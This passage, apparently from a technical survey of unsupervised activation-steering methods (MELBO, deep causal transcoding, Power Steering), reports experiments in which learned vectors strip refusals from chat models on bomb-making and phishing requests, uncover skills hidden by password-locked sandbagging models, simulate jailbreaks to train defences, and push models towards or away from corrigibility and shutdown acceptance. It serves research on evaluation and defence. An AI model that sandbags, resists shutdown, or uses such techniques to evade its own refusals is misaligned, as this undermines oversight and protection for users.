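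With 512 units, the exponential fit settles in about 10 rounds of one backward pass per unit, or about 5,120 passes in total. On Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, the full Jacobian takes 4,096 passes, so the exponential fit needs only about a quarter more than the exact linear one. Both counts are for one prompt. Mack and Turner report learning 512 vectors from a single prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model in about 30 seconds on one H100 GPU, whereas the original MELBO search needed 100 to 1,000 steps to find its vectors. These figures don't include the work of interpreting what the 512 vectors do.

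### Choosing the length R

In the original MELBO work, $R$ needed more trial and error than any other setting, and the form of the loss may explain this. When $R$ is very small, the factor $R^k$ makes the higher-derivative terms negligible, so the Jacobian dominates and the fit misses what the linear method misses. When $R$ is very large, the high-order terms dominate, and they are probably mostly noise.

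Mack and Turner look for the intermediate value of $R$ at which the linear approximation starts to fail. They draw random directions, predict the change at the target layer from the Jacobian, measure the actual change, and increase $R$ until the error relative to the prediction reaches a set value of 0.5. For example, if the target layer moves by $R+0.25R^2$ when the Jacobian predicts $R$, the relative error is $0.25R$, which reaches 0.5 at $R=2$.

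Their published formula uses the absolute squared error, summed over the random directions. This is odd because the sum depends on how many directions one draws and how large the model's activations are. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the rule as a relative error, which makes it easier to see how one value could suit different models.

With the value 0.5 and a gap of ten layers, the procedure gave usable vector lengths on several models of about 7 billion parameters. It also seemed to work on the 64-layer Qwen-1.5-32B-Chat, although this is based on a couple of hours of experimenting. On that model, one of the vectors derived from a single request for bomb-making instructions was for music theory. With it, the model explained that a "bomb" is a powerful chord and treated identity theft as borrowing another song's melody.

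The calibration rule failed on one model, a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct that its developers had trained, as a defence, to produce gibberish in response to harmful requests. The calibrated length, 0.21, was too small to have any meaningful effect on the model's text, so Mack and Turner multiplied it by four. The best vector then made the model comply with 62% of harmful requests, compared with the 6.2% that its developers had reported for an earlier attack on its activations. The procedure therefore gives a starting point for $R$, but the researcher still has to read some output to check it.

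### How many prompts the fits need

Mack and Turner compared the fits on refusal in Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat, using 521 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark. They shuffled the instructions ten times. For each shuffle, they trained on the first 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 16 instructions, with layer 10 as the source and layer 20 as the target. Each fit produced 512 vectors, which for the linear and quadratic fits were 256 vectors and their negatives. They then chose the vector that did best on the first 32 instructions and tested it on the last 100.

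The score was the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry" as the opening word. The exponential fit scored highest at every sample size. The exponential, quadratic and low-compute linear fits all scored about 8, which makes "Sure" about 3,000 times as likely as "Sorry". The best vector from the exact Jacobian scored about −6, so "Sorry" was still far more likely than "Sure".

Mack and Turner conclude that forcing the directions to be orthogonal hurts the exact linear fit. That can't be the whole explanation, because the input directions of the linear fit that takes less compute are also singular vectors, and therefore orthogonal. The result also doesn't rule out the Jacobian in general, since *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* later got strong steering from a related calculation.

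The exponential fit scored highest with 12 prompts and slightly lower with 16, though the error bars were wide. Twelve prompts are probably enough, and Mack and Turner think 8 may be. The curves were nearly flat from 2 prompts on, so the number hardly seems to matter for a behaviour as prominent as refusal. A rarer behaviour might need more.

The opening word of a response is a rough measure of whether a model complies, and the experiment didn't score the fluency of what followed, although the published examples are fluent. The experiment shows which version of DCT to use, but without a CAA baseline it doesn't show whether DCT is better than subtraction.

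For a single prominent behaviour, Mack and Turner recommend first trying the linear fit, which takes little compute. But it can find at most 32 interesting directions, so someone who wants a broad list of what a model can do should use the exponential fit.

### Password-locked models

The test closest to MELBO's original purpose used a model with a hidden skill. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, would undermine any safety decision based on what a model appears unable to do. To study it, researchers build models that hide a skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes the method. For each problem in a training set, the researchers collect answers from a weak model and a strong one. They then fine-tune a model to give the strong answer when a password appears before and after the problem, and the weak answer otherwise. The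 default password is "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contains a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model learns to respond to the right phrase rather than to any odd sentence.

Mack and Turner used a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B locked in this way to imitate a much weaker model's answers. On the MATH competition problems, it scores 65% with the password and 3% without. They trained 512 vectors on 8 problems with the same settings as before, picked the vector that scored best on 32 further problems, and tested it on 100 new ones, where the steered model got 23% right.

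Mack had announced the rise from 3% to 23% in an earlier comment, and the full results confirm both numbers. They also give the unlocked accuracy of 65%, which means the vector closed 20 of the 62 points between locked and unlocked accuracy, or 32% of the gap. With only 100 test problems, the true accuracy with the vector could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%.

That is a real success for a method whose objective contains no mathematics and no answers. An evaluator using only ordinary tests would have concluded that the locked model couldn't do this kind of problem, and DCT would have corrected that mistake. But the 23% is only a lower bound, and the evaluator couldn't infer from it that the model could reach 65%.

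Choosing the vector did require correct answers. Finding the best of 512 vectors on 32 problems takes 16,384 graded solutions, which is easy for mathematics but much harder for a task like planning a cyberattack. It's also unclear why steering failed to close two thirds of the gap. The vector may have only partly disabled the password lock, or it may have disabled it completely but damaged the model's arithmetic, as the concept vectors of Bao and colleagues did. Steering the model with the password present would help to distinguish these explanations.

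A higher score under steering doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything, either. The MELBO vector that made a small Qwen model write out its arithmetic also raised its accuracy, and nobody had locked that model. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) suggests a possible way to tell a hidden skill from an unused one. Small random noise raised the score of a locked Mistral 7B on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, in all five repetitions, but gave no detectable gain when the model received the password. If this holds for other models, improvement under noise is a sign that a model may be hiding a skill. It also means that DCT's 23% should be compared with the score for random vectors of the same length, which Mack and Turner don't give.

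A password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals or its reasoning about the situation, according to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested detection methods on ten models derived from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The paper adds that methods that succeed once the testers know the answer might have failed in a blind test. Mack and Turner knew that their model had a lock and which subject it covered.

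*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) disputes a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, which it describes as finding that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden skills but activation steering could not. The 2026 paper's own form of steering, applied at selected places inside the network, matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice reasoning in eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and recovered locked coding skills in three. The paper also found a similar lock in models that had learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning, which is arguably more natural than a password. These results don't carry over directly to DCT, because a multiple-choice answer depends on a single token while a MATH problem requires a whole solution. They do suggest that Mack and Turner's 32% reflects the particular vector or method, not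 a general limit on what changing activations can achieve.

### As a baseline for controlling tone

Mack and Turner never compared DCT systematically with CAA, but Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond Linear Steering*, while testing their own method, K-Steering. K-Steering trains a small classifier to recognize several styles from a model's activations and then steers along the classifier's gradient. They tested it on six conversational tones and ten debating styles, using Llama, Mistral and OLMo models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

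DCT uses no labels, so its vectors had to be matched to the styles afterwards. Each of 256 learned vectors was tried on 100 samples, and the vector kept for each style was the one that most increased a classifier's confidence that the style was present. The strength for each method was set to the highest value at which GPT-4o-mini still judged the text coherent.

The comparison with CAA depends on the task. When Oozeer and colleagues steered towards one, two or three styles at once, DCT increased the classifier's confidence more than CAA in 8 of 15 settings and less in 6, with one tie. K-Steering beat both or tied for first place in 14. When they steered towards more familiar targets on questions from TruthfulQA, CAA did better on all four:

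| Target | CAA | DCT |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Refusal | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Toxicity | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Unhelpfulness | 0.49 | 0.31 |

They also tried to remove each style from the Llama model by deleting the corresponding direction, and here CAA scored higher for 15 of the 16 styles. One reason may be that removing a behaviour requires deleting the direction the model itself uses for it, which needn't be the best vector for adding that behaviour.

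DCT probably did worse here than it could have. Oozeer and colleagues trained it over the last five layers of each model, while Mack and Turner recommend a gap of about ten layers, starting early. A vector added near the end has few layers left to act through, and the short gap gives unimportant effects less time to fade. But the method itself also explains part of the deficit. CAA computes a vector for "empathetic" from examples of empathy, whereas with DCT one has to choose the closest of its 256 vectors, and there may be no close match.

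### Simulated jailbreaks for training a defence

Having no target is an advantage when preparing for things nobody has thought of yet. Chen and colleagues wanted to protect models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. Defences that learn from known jailbreaks tend to fail on new kinds. In their test, an existing steering defence called AlphaSteer, trained on only one kind of jailbreak, had an average harmfulness score of 32% on the other five, where 0% is harmless.

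Their solution is to simulate successful jailbreaks with unsupervised vectors. They learn 512 vectors from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, using a close variant of the DCT objective that has the same reward for a large change along an output direction but a simpler penalty for overlap. Depending on the model, between 148 and 267 of the 512 vectors made it comply when added to a single harmful request, although the training used no examples of jailbreaks.

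The defence is a small network that assigns a score to each activation, high for refusals and low for everything else. When a user sends a prompt, the defence moves the activation in 20 small steps that increase its score. Training alternates between searching for vectors that produce compliant states the current defence barely corrects and updating the defence to push those states back towards refusal. The updates also keep the score nearly flat around harmless prompts, so that the defence barely moves their activations.

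The table gives the average harmfulness score under six kinds of jailbreak and the share of harmless but borderline questions that the model refused. Among the rival methods, AlphaSteer led to the fewest refusals of these questions.

| Model | Harmfulness: undefended / AlphaSteer / Chen and colleagues | Wrong refusals: undefended / AlphaSteer / Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9% / 5.4% / 4.0% | 7.4% / 24.4% / 16.6% |
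| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 59.7% / 5.9% / 5.3% | 1.7% / 25.6% / 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% / 4.5% / 4.5% | 4.6% / 25.5% / 23.3% |

AlphaSteer's training data included jailbreaks and the new defence's did not, so matching AlphaSteer's protection is already a good result. The main gain is fewer wrong refusals, though they were still 2 to 12 times as frequent as without a defence. Part of that gain may come from the new defence's training data, which included 500 borderline questions from the same benchmark that measures wrong refusals. When attackers optimized their prompts against the defended Mistral, the harmfulness score for that kind of attack rose from 7.1% to as much as 15.5%, still far below the 63.3% without the defence.

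Chen and colleagues also trained a defence on jailbreaks simulated with a stated target, which was to make the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase such as "sure, here is the step". The resulting activations resembled those of only some real kinds of jailbreak, and the defence stopped improving early. The unsupervised vectors covered all six kinds increasingly well and gave a stronger defence. Chen and colleagues expect gaps to remain for requests written in ciphers or encodings such as base64, because adding a vector to an ordinary refused request may not be able to produce the same activations.

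## Many different vectors for one behaviour

MELBO keeps its vectors at right angles to each other, which is meant to make them produce different behaviours. But vectors at right angles can also produce the same behaviour. In 2024, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner searched for such vectors and found more than 800 that make Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, answer in code.

### The search for copies

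They began with a vector that MELBO had found at layer 8, which makes the model respond in Python. The procedure then produces copies of it:

1. Run the model on one prompt with the original vector and record the activations at layer 16, averaged over the prompt's tokens.
2. Train a new vector at layer 8 by gradient descent until it brings about the same average at layer 16.
3. After every training step, delete any part of the new vector that points along the original or along an earlier copy.
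4. Add the finished copy to the list and start on the next one.

With $\mathbf{v}_0$ for the original vector, $\mathbf{v}_1,\dots,\mathbf{v}_{k-1}$ for the copies so far, and $\bar{\mathbf{z}}(\mathbf{v})$ for the average layer-16 activation under $\mathbf{v}$, the next copy solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}}\ \lVert \bar{\mathbf{z}}(\mathbf{v})-\bar{\mathbf{z}}(\mathbf{v}_0)\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j=0\ \text{ for } j=0,\dots,k-1 .$$

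Unlike MELBO, which rewards any large change at the target layer, this objective rewards one particular change and doesn't limit the vectors' length. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so the search could find at most 2,048 vectors. It found 1,558 before the new ones shrank to zero.

The published outputs all respond to a request for bomb-making instructions, which was probably the training prompt too. Without steering, the model refuses. With the original vector, it writes a harmless Python class called "Bomb". The copies have much the same effect until far down the list, with the code mostly in Python and occasionally in another language, such as JavaScript. Copy 894 makes the model refuse and then offer some pseudocode. After about the 1,030th copy, most outputs contain no code, and after about the 1,300th, nearly all are refusals.

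Goldman-Wetzler and Turner also measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities under each copy and under the original. The divergence stayed near zero for roughly the first 700 copies, then swung between low and high values before settling at a high one. So the figure of 800 comes from reading outputs on one prompt, supported by a measurement at one token. They say the coding also occurs with other kinds of prompt but give no rates.

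The original vector has length 7, while the copies that work have a length of about 20. When the tested copies were scaled down to length 7, they had no effect, and the model refused as usual.

Averages of the copies also stop working when they are too short. The average of the first 20 copies produced a plain refusal, which at first looked like evidence that the copies don't combine. But as a reader pointed out, averaging $n$ vectors of length 20 at right angles to each other gives a vector of length $20/\sqrt{n}$. With 8 copies, the average has length 7.1, about the length at which single copies stop working. Averages that were long enough produced code again.

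### Why there might be so many

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner's first hypothesis is that the model really has many directions for coding. Because a model's concepts probably overlap and interfere, it might keep several directions for a common concept and use whichever interferes least with the rest of the text. This predicts more copies for common concepts than for rare ones. But one of them read the outputs for two rarer behaviours, answering as an alien species and posing science problems, and found about 800 working copies for those as well. The prediction had at first seemed right because the KL divergence rose much earlier for these two behaviours. They also doubted that a model would need 800 directions for code.

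Their other hypothesis is that the copies are artefacts, activations that the model never produces by itself but that happen to trigger the right response. The vectors' extra length supports this, but they also work on prompts they weren't trained on, which is evidence against it. The researchers suggested testing the hypothesis directly by letting the model write code normally and checking whether any of the copies are strongly present in its activations, but they didn't run the test.

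Readers proposed that there is only one coding direction and every copy contains a bit of it. Vectors at right angles can share a component. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (0.71, 0.71). But the squares of their similarities with a shared direction can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of 800 copies has a similarity of no more than $1/\sqrt{800}\approx 0.035$ with the coding direction. At length 20, that copy moves the activation by only 0.7 along the coding direction. The original vector would move the activation equally far with a similarity of 0.1, so the numbers are at least consistent with the proposal.

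If a push of 0.7 along the coding direction were enough to make the model write code, about 1 in 18 random vectors of length 20 would do it too. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions has a typical similarity of 0.022 with any given direction, and about 1 in 18 exceed 0.035, which gives a push of 0.7 at that length. Nobody reports seeing this, and Mack and Turner found that random vectors of any length rarely do anything coherent and new. One shared direction with a purely linear effect is therefore probably not the full explanation.

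A weaker explanation is that different vectors lead to the same later state. The layers between 8 and 16 are not linear, so they can turn quite different inputs into nearly the same output. Suppose a later layer switches to code whenever either of two entries exceeds 1. Then (2, 0) and (0, 2) both work, although they are orthogonal. A reader compared the layer-16 activations under the different vectors and found them closely aligned, whereas activations under random vectors were not. The vectors were trained to produce this alignment, so the measurement confirms that the search succeeded but doesn't show that the model ever reaches this state in these ways without steering.

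Training also doesn't always find many equally good vectors for one behaviour. Sinii and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning reward for mathematics to train three vectors at right angles to each other, at layers 14 and 15. Accuracy fell with each additional vector, which they contrast with the coding result. Their training had to find a new way to raise accuracy each time, whereas Goldman-Wetzler and Turner trained vectors to reproduce a known downstream state, which may be much easier.

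### Adding and removing give different answers

Deep causal transcoding also produced many vectors for one behaviour, though it was not designed to. Mack and Turner used it to learn 512 directions from eight harmful requests to Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat, then added each direction separately. At least 240 of them made the model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

These directions overlap but are far from identical. Their average absolute cosine similarity is 0.36, compared with about 0.01 for random directions in that model. They also don't lie in a small subspace.

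If each vector were a single true direction plus independent noise, averaging them should help. Two such vectors with a similarity of 0.36 to each other would each have a similarity of 0.6 to the true direction, because $0.6^2=0.36$. Averaging 240 of them would cancel the noise and leave a vector very close to the true direction. At the same length, it would push about 1.7 times as far along that direction as a typical single vector. When Mack and Turner added the average, it beat the typical single vector but not the best one. They conclude that the vectors aren't noisy versions of one feature. However, their score was only the difference between the logits of two opening words, and pushing harder along the right direction might not keep raising it.

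Deleting a direction from the model's activations gave the opposite result to adding one. Single directions did poorly, and the average did better than the best of them. The geometry makes this plausible. Deleting a direction with a similarity of 0.6 to the one the model uses removes only 36% of the component along the model's direction, so a slightly wrong direction can work well when added and be nearly useless when deleted. The result also fits CAA's lead over DCT at removing styles in the K-Steering experiments.

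Mack and Turner suggest that the model has a primary direction, which it uses on ordinary text, and many secondary ones that have the same effect if something pushes the activations along them. This would reconcile their result with earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who used contrasting prompts to trace refusal to one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also reports that several distinct directions control refusal about equally well in a smaller Qwen model, but that they don't capture everything refusal means in other contexts.

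### Enough to cause a behaviour

If adding a vector produces a behaviour, the direction is sufficient to cause it. To claim that the model normally uses that direction, a researcher also needs to show, for example, that the behaviour weakens when the direction is removed and that the direction is active when the model shows the behaviour without steering. Training a vector on outputs can't provide this evidence, because the loss depends only on the output and not on how the model produces it.

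Trained vectors also vary from run to run. When Wang and colleagues retrained the vectors that taught Gemma hidden functions from five random starting points, the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity to each other. A difference of means converges as the number of pairs grows because it is computed from averages, but Braun's seven kinds of prompt still gave quite different vectors.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows that a vector's apparent success can be misleading. It compares function vectors, which are extracted from a model's activations to make it carry out a task, with other directions of equal length. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalized scale, while the four controls ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.54, which would have looked like a success without the controls. A random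 direction scored only 0.18, but three controls with some structure of their own scored 0.61 to 0.67.

The same paper then kept the task fixed and swapped the labels the model had to answer with. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse. The vector was presumably pushing the model towards particular answers rather than changing how it interpreted the task.

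Sometimes one behaviour probably does have several distinct directions. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) attributes 42% of the variation in direction for the concepts it studies to the concept taking different forms in different contexts, which no single vector can represent. Unlike the 800 interchangeable coding vectors, each of these directions would matter in its own contexts, and a researcher could identify those contexts by testing where the direction works.

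### Can any steering vector be unique?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the ambiguity is unavoidable. For a small push, the change in the logits is approximately $J\mathbf{v}$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits. If some direction $\mathbf{n}$ has no effect, so that $J\mathbf{n}=0$, then

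$$J(\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{n}) = J\mathbf{v},$$

and no test of the outputs can distinguish $\mathbf{v}$ from $\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{n}$. The vectors (0, 1) and (3, 1) in the two-dimensional example are such a pair.

The algebra is right, but it assumes that some directions have no effect on the logits. The logits have many more entries than the residual stream, so every direction could in principle affect them. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may have some on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of dimensions are inert, but they compute this from how much activations vary on 200 prompts, not from $J$, and they acknowledge that they haven't checked that the two agree. The two could disagree if MELBO's premise is right that a direction can be nearly absent from ordinary activations and still have a large effect.

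Their experiments used mean-difference vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random vector of length 1, at right angles to the steering vector, changed the trait scores that classifiers gave the outputs by an average of only about 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. This is weak evidence that different vectors can produce the same behaviour if the original vector is much longer than 1, because the addition then hardly alters it. They also compared the mean difference with the main direction of variation in the activations. The two had cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32 and gave nearly the same trait scores. Different vectors may therefore produce the same behaviour, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, and the comparison has no unsteered baseline to rule this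 out.

A test on the logits themselves suggests the opposite. The added vector was as long as the steering vector, and on Qwen it moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as steering had. By the null-space argument, an inert direction should hardly move them. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that, on Qwen, adding the vector moved the logits only 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one. But the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1.41 times their length, so a model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of 0.71. The Qwen result is therefore about what one would expect with no inert directions. On Llama the ratio was lower, at 0.47 to 0.68.

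The paper makes a good case that behaviour alone can't identify a vector, but its measurements don't establish how large the set of equivalent vectors is. The coding vectors are better evidence of its size.

One response is the method in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), which aims to find concept directions that are unique except for their order and scale. The paper predicts that directions without this property may steer well on familiar data but fail when the data change.

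For extracted vectors, a simpler check may be to measure the separation between positive and negative activations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) planted known features in synthetic data and found that this separation was a strong indicator of whether the extracted direction matched the true one. The paper covers only CAA and warns that the result may not hold for optimized vectors.

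### Tying a vector to real text

Another way to narrow the choice is to require that some input produces the vector's effect. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, takes a step in this direction. Despite its title, it optimizes text, searching for 20 tokens to put after a user's message so that the model's activations match those that a given steering vector would cause.

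The steering vector is a difference of means, in the main experiment between German and English question-and-answer texts. With $\mathbf{t}_{\ell,p}$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ after adding the vector, and $\mathbf{a}_{\ell,p}(s)$ for the activation with the added text $s$ instead, the search minimizes

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\lVert \mathbf{a}_{\ell,p}(s)-\mathbf{t}_{\ell,p}\rVert^2$$

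over four layers and the fixed formatting tokens between the message and the answer. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so the search uses gradients to suggest replacements and keeps the swap that lowers the loss most.

On Gemma 2 2B, adding the vector directly made the model answer in German on 27 of 30 English prompts, and the optimized texts did so on 26. Searching instead for a text that made the model open with a fixed German sentence worked on only 11. Akar then turned the texts back into vectors by subtracting the activations without the added text from those with it. At the better of two strengths, the average of these vectors produced German on 24 prompts, and using a separate vector for each prompt produced it on 19. As with CAA, averaging seems to remove what is specific to one text.

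The recovered vectors are thus slightly worse than the difference of means. It's hard to say whether going through text narrowed the range of vectors, because Akar doesn't report the recovered vectors' cosine similarity to the original or to each other. The test is also circular for this purpose, since the search targeted the original vector's activations from the start. A stronger test would optimize the text for the behaviour alone and then check whether independent runs produce similar vectors.

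Requiring real tokens does rule out some solutions. When Akar let the 20 tokens be arbitrary vectors, the model answered in German on 97% of prompts, compared with 53% for real tokens at the same strength. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token reduced the rate to zero. The unrestricted search had found inputs that no text resembles, as an unrestricted search for steering vectors also can. Mishra and colleagues proved that steered activations never exactly equal prompted ones, but the real-token result shows that text can come close enough to reproduce the behaviour.

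The optimized strings consist of real tokens, but they are mostly unreadable. One string trained for many prompts on Gemma 2 2B worked on only 5% of prompts on the 9B version. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the string as fluent text halfway through the search, the final version worked on all 30 test prompts in the larger model. This suggests that requiring readable text works better than allowing any text, at least for German, which one can request directly. For refusal, the rewriting mostly made results worse, and the activations could closely match the target without producing the behaviour.

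## CAA, MELBO and Power Steering compared on Qwen3-14B

Someone who only wants to steer a model may care less about which of many equivalent vectors the model uses on ordinary text than about how little compute a search without labels needs to find one that works. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, ICML 2026) replaces MELBO's gradient ascent with a short calculation on the Jacobian. It compares this method, called Power Steering, with MELBO and CAA on Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model from Alibaba. Ayyub had already described the method and a smaller comparison in a March 2026 post, *Power Steering*.

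### Power iteration

For very short vectors, the direction that MELBO looks for is the top right singular vector of the Jacobian $J$. Computing the whole Jacobian would take thousands of backward passes for each pair of layers. Power iteration finds the top direction without it, by starting from a random vector $\mathbf{v}$ and repeating

$$\mathbf{v}\ \leftarrow\ \frac{J^\top J\,\mathbf{v}}{\lVert J^\top J\,\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

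In a model with two entries per token and $J=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, a push on the first entry moves the target layer three times as far as an equal push on the second. Then $J^\top J=\mathrm{diag}(9,1)$. Starting from (1, 1), one round gives (9, 1) and the next gives (81, 1). Rescaling to length 1 doesn't change the ratio between the entries, which reaches 59,049 to 1 after five rounds. The vector is then almost exactly (1, 0).

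Each round multiplies every component by the square of its singular value. *JIVE* (2026), a method for making a generative model's samples more varied, uses the same squaring and can stop after one round. The iteration separates two directions slowly when their singular values are close. With $\mathrm{diag}(3, 2.9)$, the ratio after five rounds is only 1.4 to 1, so the result is still a mixture of the two directions.

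Ordinary backpropagation computes $J^\top\mathbf{u}$ for any vector $\mathbf{u}$ in one backward pass, but it doesn't directly give $J\mathbf{v}$. Ayyub gets it from the identity

$$(J^\top\mathbf{u})\cdot\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{u}\cdot(J\mathbf{v}).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\mathbf{u}$, so its gradient with respect to $\mathbf{u}$ is $J\mathbf{v}$. Each round therefore takes a forward pass and three backward passes, which compute $J^\top\mathbf{u}$, then $J\mathbf{v}$, then $J^\top(J\mathbf{v})$. *JIVE* approximates $J\mathbf{v}$ more simply, by running the model with and without a tiny push and dividing the difference by the size of the push.

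To get 12 vectors, Ayyub runs the iteration on 12 starting vectors at once and makes them orthogonal after every round, since otherwise they would all converge on the same direction. Five rounds were enough for every model and pair of layers in the post. The reported figure of about 15 passes per pair comes from five rounds of three passes. Each vector needs its own backward passes, so Ayyub and Strand apparently count a batch of 12 vectors as one pass.

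That is far less than the 100 to 1,000 steps of the original MELBO search. Compared with the exponential version of DCT, the saving comes from computing fewer vectors, because DCT needs only about 10 backward passes for each of its 512 vectors.

### A map of every pair of layers

MELBO's users choose the source and target layers by rule of thumb, but Power Steering needs little enough compute to try every pair. For one prompt on Qwen3-8B, computing 12 vectors for each pair took about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. Ayyub then added each vector to the model, measured the change in next-token probabilities as KL divergence, and generated text only for the pairs where at least one vector's KL divergence exceeded a threshold.

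This filter lets through some uninteresting vectors, such as ones that caused a large divergence but changed only the formatting or produced one nonsensical token before the usual answer. The map probably also misses some behaviours, because power iteration doesn't determine a vector's sign and Ayyub tried only one sign for each vector.

Most of the experiments used a fixed strength of 10, but the MLP outputs in Qwen3-8B are about 50 times as long in late layers as in early ones. Steering early layers at this strength therefore made the text incoherent, while steering late layers had little effect. Setting the vector's length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream solved both problems.

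The map's main prompt was a request for a phishing email, which the model normally refuses to write. The top vector from each of six source layers made the model comply, sometimes with a note that the email was for training purposes. As in the DCT experiments on refusal, several orthogonal vectors could have the same effect. For a given source layer, the top vector hardly depended on the target layer. For example, two vectors from layer 14, computed for target layers 19 and 27, had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Vectors from different source layers pointed in unrelated directions. According to Ayyub and Strand, the vectors from this one prompt also weakened refusals for some, but not all, harm categories in AdvBench.

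Power Steering worked best on what Ayyub calls decision forks, prompts that the model could plausibly answer in two competing ways, such as refusing or complying. On requests for code or stories, it mostly changed style and formatting. In one exception, the prompt asked for a letter from a lighthouse keeper who might not survive the night's storm, and a low-ranked vector made the model decline and suggest seeking support. Ayyub says the model had no reason to refuse, but the letter resembles a message from someone in distress, so the vector may have triggered a response like the crisis-line answers in the ARENA replication of MELBO.

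### Three methods on corrigibility

Corrigibility here means that a model defers to people and accepts being changed or shut down. Anthropic's model-written question sets include one on corrigibility and one on survival instinct, or resistance to shutdown. In a typical question, the model is told that a new version of it will get more reward for simple and concise language, and is asked whether it consents to the update. Ayyub made the vectors for Qwen3-14B as follows.

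| Method | Prompts used to make the vectors | Layers | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 150, from both sets | 22 | 1 |
| MELBO | 1, on corrigibility | 7 (source), 32 (target) | 12 |
| Power Steering | 1, on corrigibility | 7 (source), 32 (target) | 12 |
| Power Steering, several prompts | 32, from both sets | 7 (source), 32 (target) | 12 |

The test used 60 questions from each set, with the corrigible answer balanced between A and B. For each method with 12 candidate vectors, Ayyub kept the one that changed the logit difference between the two answers most strongly and steadily as the steering strength increased. Ayyub then used the chosen vectors to steer generated answers at strengths from −25 to 25.

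MELBO and Power Steering performed about equally well, and both steered more strongly than CAA. All the methods had more effect on the corrigibility questions than on the survival questions. Power Steering generalized no better with 32 prompts from both sets than with one corrigibility prompt. Ayyub suggests that the model's structure, rather than the number of prompts, may limit this generalization.

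CAA did better in one respect, because the model steered with its vector still chose a clear answer at every strength. At high strengths, the other methods made the model choose neither option much more often, usually more so in one steering direction than the other.

For the conference version, Ayyub and Strand extended the comparison to seven of Anthropic's evaluations of risks from advanced AI. They scored both the logits of the first answer token and generated text, which a language model judged. MELBO and Power Steering again steered more strongly than CAA on the evaluation each vector was made for, and also transferred better to the others. MELBO and Power Steering performed almost equally on the logits, but MELBO had a modest advantage on generated text. The logit score thus slightly overstates how well Power Steering does relative to MELBO on generated text, which is closer to what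 a user would see.

### How even the comparison was

The March comparison chose vectors by their effect on the evaluation questions, apparently the same 120 used for the final results. This could inflate the chosen vectors' scores. If all 12 candidates had a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of each score would be about 4.6 percentage points, and the top candidate would on average score about 7 points above its true rate. The bias would be smaller if the vectors tended to succeed on the same questions. Mack and Turner avoided this problem in the DCT experiments by choosing vectors on 32 instructions and testing them on 100 others.

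The MELBO and Power Steering vectors each came from a single prompt, but to choose one of them Ayyub needed to know the corrigible answer to 120 questions, which is nearly as much labelled data as CAA's 150 prompts. MELBO and Power Steering save work mainly because the same 12 candidate vectors could be screened for other behaviours too, whereas CAA needs new pairs for each.

Ayyub picked Power Steering's vector 9 of 12. The logit scores identified it as the useful direction, which the ranking by singular value, or size of effect on the target layer, did not. The singular values are nearly equal beyond about the fifth, so each vector there is a somewhat arbitrary mixture of directions, as in the example with $\mathrm{diag}(3, 2.9)$. A second run could therefore give a different vector 9.

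The choice of layers probably favoured CAA, because layer 22 had worked well for CAA in Ayyub's earlier experiments, while layers 7 and 32 came from a rule of thumb in the original MELBO work. Ayyub expects that better layer pairs exist but didn't have the computing budget to map them in the 14-billion-parameter model.

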